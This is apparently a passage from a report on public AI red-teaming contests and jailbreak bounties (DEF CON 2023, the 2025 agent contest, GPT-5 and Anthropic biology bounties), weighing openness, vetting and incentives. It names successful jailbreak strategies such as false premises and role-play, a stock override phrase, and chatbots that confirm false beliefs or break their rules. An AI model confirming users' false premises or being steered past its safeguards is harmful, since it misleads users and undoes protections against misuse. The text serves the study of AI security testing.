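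The organisers found that entrants did best when they started from a false premise. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar isn't a significant iron producer, but the chatbot described its large reserves of high-quality ore. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Chowdhury concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

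Reports seem to conflict on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that asking a chatbot to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother mostly failed. But the organisers' executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and storytelling among the most successful strategies. Both could be true if developers had trained their models to resist well-known scripts but not new ones.

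Entrants also favoured some challenges over others. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, 12 times as many as they held about overcorrection. A large crowd can therefore examine some subjects thoroughly and others very little.

### Criticism and the organisers' reply

An entrant who tried all 21 challenges had less than two and a half minutes for each. This was long enough to catch a chatbot making a single false claim, such as describing a volcano that doesn't exist, but not to investigate a pattern. One security researcher with 20 years' experience of hacking contests told CyberScoop that he had struggled.

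The companies also had a lot of influence. Humane Intelligence said it had led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society groups. The final report had authors from Google and Cohere, and the companies could review it before publication. The published conversations didn't show which company had made each model, so no company faced the public pressure that *Gender Shades* had put on Microsoft and IBM.

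The public waited longer than the companies for the results. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) described a plan to give the companies the data first, with a public report and access for researchers later. Mislove, one of the pymetrics auditors, was then working at the White House. The organisers published their report in April 2024, eight months after the event. They had announced a timetable for papers and data, but not for fixing the problems found.

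Entrants had mixed feelings too. A community college student told Singh and colleagues that the event could make AI development fairer, but she worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". Hired testers similarly complain that companies rarely tell them what was fixed. Some practitioners worry that red-teaming becomes "security theater", a charge Singh and colleagues take from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

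The organisers conceded some of this. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said that it had been hard to get the companies to come and that the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like". According to the report, its analysis was done independently. Chowdhury also argued that a public event brings in a wider range of views than a professional red team. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, since stricter terms might have kept the companies away.

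The organisers' 2024 event was a better reply. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village admits that single examples of bad behaviour can show testers where to look but aren't a proper evaluation. This time entrants had to write reports on flaws in one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. If an entrant disputed the institute's verdict, independent experts would help settle the dispute. The organisers also promised to publish all the data shortly after the event.

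According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers took part in a bounty event for OLMo, the Allen Institute's language model. A panel from OLMo's safety programme paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to say more about its purpose, abilities or hazards. This partly avoided the argument about what counts as bias, because the panel only had to agree on whether users needed a warning, not on whether an answer was unfair. The panel could also act on a report at once by changing the documentation, even if nobody knew how to change the model. However, the Allen Institute already published its models openly, so it had less to lose from disclosure than most commercial developers.

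### Contests on agents and biological misuse

In 2025, sponsors of contests on frontier models offered much larger prizes for narrower tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran an open contest that spring on AI agents. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Entrants got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour many times. Gray Swan published success rates and a ranking of entrants under their pseudonyms.

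Biology bounties are more restricted. That September, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5, meaning a single prompt that got the model past its safeguards on all ten of OpenAI's biology test questions. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI admitted only people it had invited or whose applications it had approved, and a confidentiality agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

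| Contest | Who could enter | Prizes | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 in total | The model, its code, the rubric and the winning findings |
| DEF CON, 2023 | People at the conference, including sponsored students | Three graphics processors worth about $4,500 each | A report, and conversations without the companies' names |
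| Agents, 2025 | Anyone | $171,800 in total | Success rates and a ranking of entrants |
| GPT-5 biology bounty, 2025 | People OpenAI approved | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | The rules, but not entrants' findings |

Anthropic has run both invitation-only and public red-teaming events. It first invited testers to attack a prototype of its filters for blocking questions about weapons, then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025. In May it ran another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks.

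### Many viewpoints or a few experts

Bias contests benefit from entrants with different backgrounds. At DEF CON, a German doctoral student noticed that models stated false facts more confidently in German than in English. A visitor from Oklahoma noticed that a model had praised an early leader of the state without mentioning the racist laws that leader had promoted. Neither discovery required unusual technical skill, but a small team in San Francisco could easily have missed both. In Singapore, testers from several countries looked for bias against their own cultures, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* found that a single ordinary prompt was often enough to produce a biased response.

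Adding people helps less in testing whether a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus. Most entrants couldn't tell workable instructions from plausible but wrong ones, and a judge would need rare expertise too. An open contest would also pay strangers to practise getting weapons information out of a model, and the sponsor couldn't take back any answers they got. The developer would have to stop suspending accounts that asked about pathogens, and doing that for 50 people it has checked is much safer than doing it for everybody. The agent contest could stay open because a successful entry made a model misbehave in an invented setting and didn't give anyone instructions for a weapon.

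But vetting lets the developer choose who may look for its mistakes, so it can leave out its critics, as it can under a safe harbour. It may also choose the wrong skills, because knowing a lot about viruses doesn't make somebody good at getting around a filter. Vetting for a biology bounty would exclude the 11-year-old at DEF CON who told CyberScoop that he had broken "probably seven" models.

A sponsor could divide the work between the public and a few vetted biologists. Anybody could try to get past the filters using harmless questions that the developer has blocked for the contest, and the biologists could then test the best methods on dangerous questions. Some methods might work only on the harmless questions, but the biologists would no longer have to find every method themselves.

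### When nobody wins

Anthropic's two early tests suggest that a bounty with no winners is weak evidence that a system is secure. In the invitation-only test, 183 people spent what Anthropic estimates was more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak, despite a prize of up to $15,000. In the public test of the revised filters, 339 people took part, and four passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

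The first result was still good evidence that the prototype could withstand a lot of effort by capable people, and most criminals would give up sooner. But it didn't show that no method existed, or that the next version would hold up as well. Anthropic had changed the filters to refuse fewer harmless requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the new version and how much from new participants.

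A contest can also have no winner because the prize is too small. Suppose an expert thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 if she works for 100 hours. Her expected pay is $12.50 an hour, and less if somebody else might win first. She may reasonably decide not to enter, while a determined attacker with a different motive keeps trying.

The results also depend on how the event defines success. If success requires a universal jailbreak, one that works on every question, an entrant who gets dangerous answers to nine questions out of ten fails, even though nine answers might be enough for an attacker. And if nobody gets a useful answer, outsiders can't tell whether the filters worked or the model lacked the information, which is also a problem with test accounts.

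Finally, an entry counts as a success only if the sponsor accepts it. At DEF CON in 2023, graders rejected more than half of the submissions, but outsiders could later read the conversations. An entrant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected her biology entry can't ask an outsider to review it, because she has signed an agreement not to show it to anyone else.
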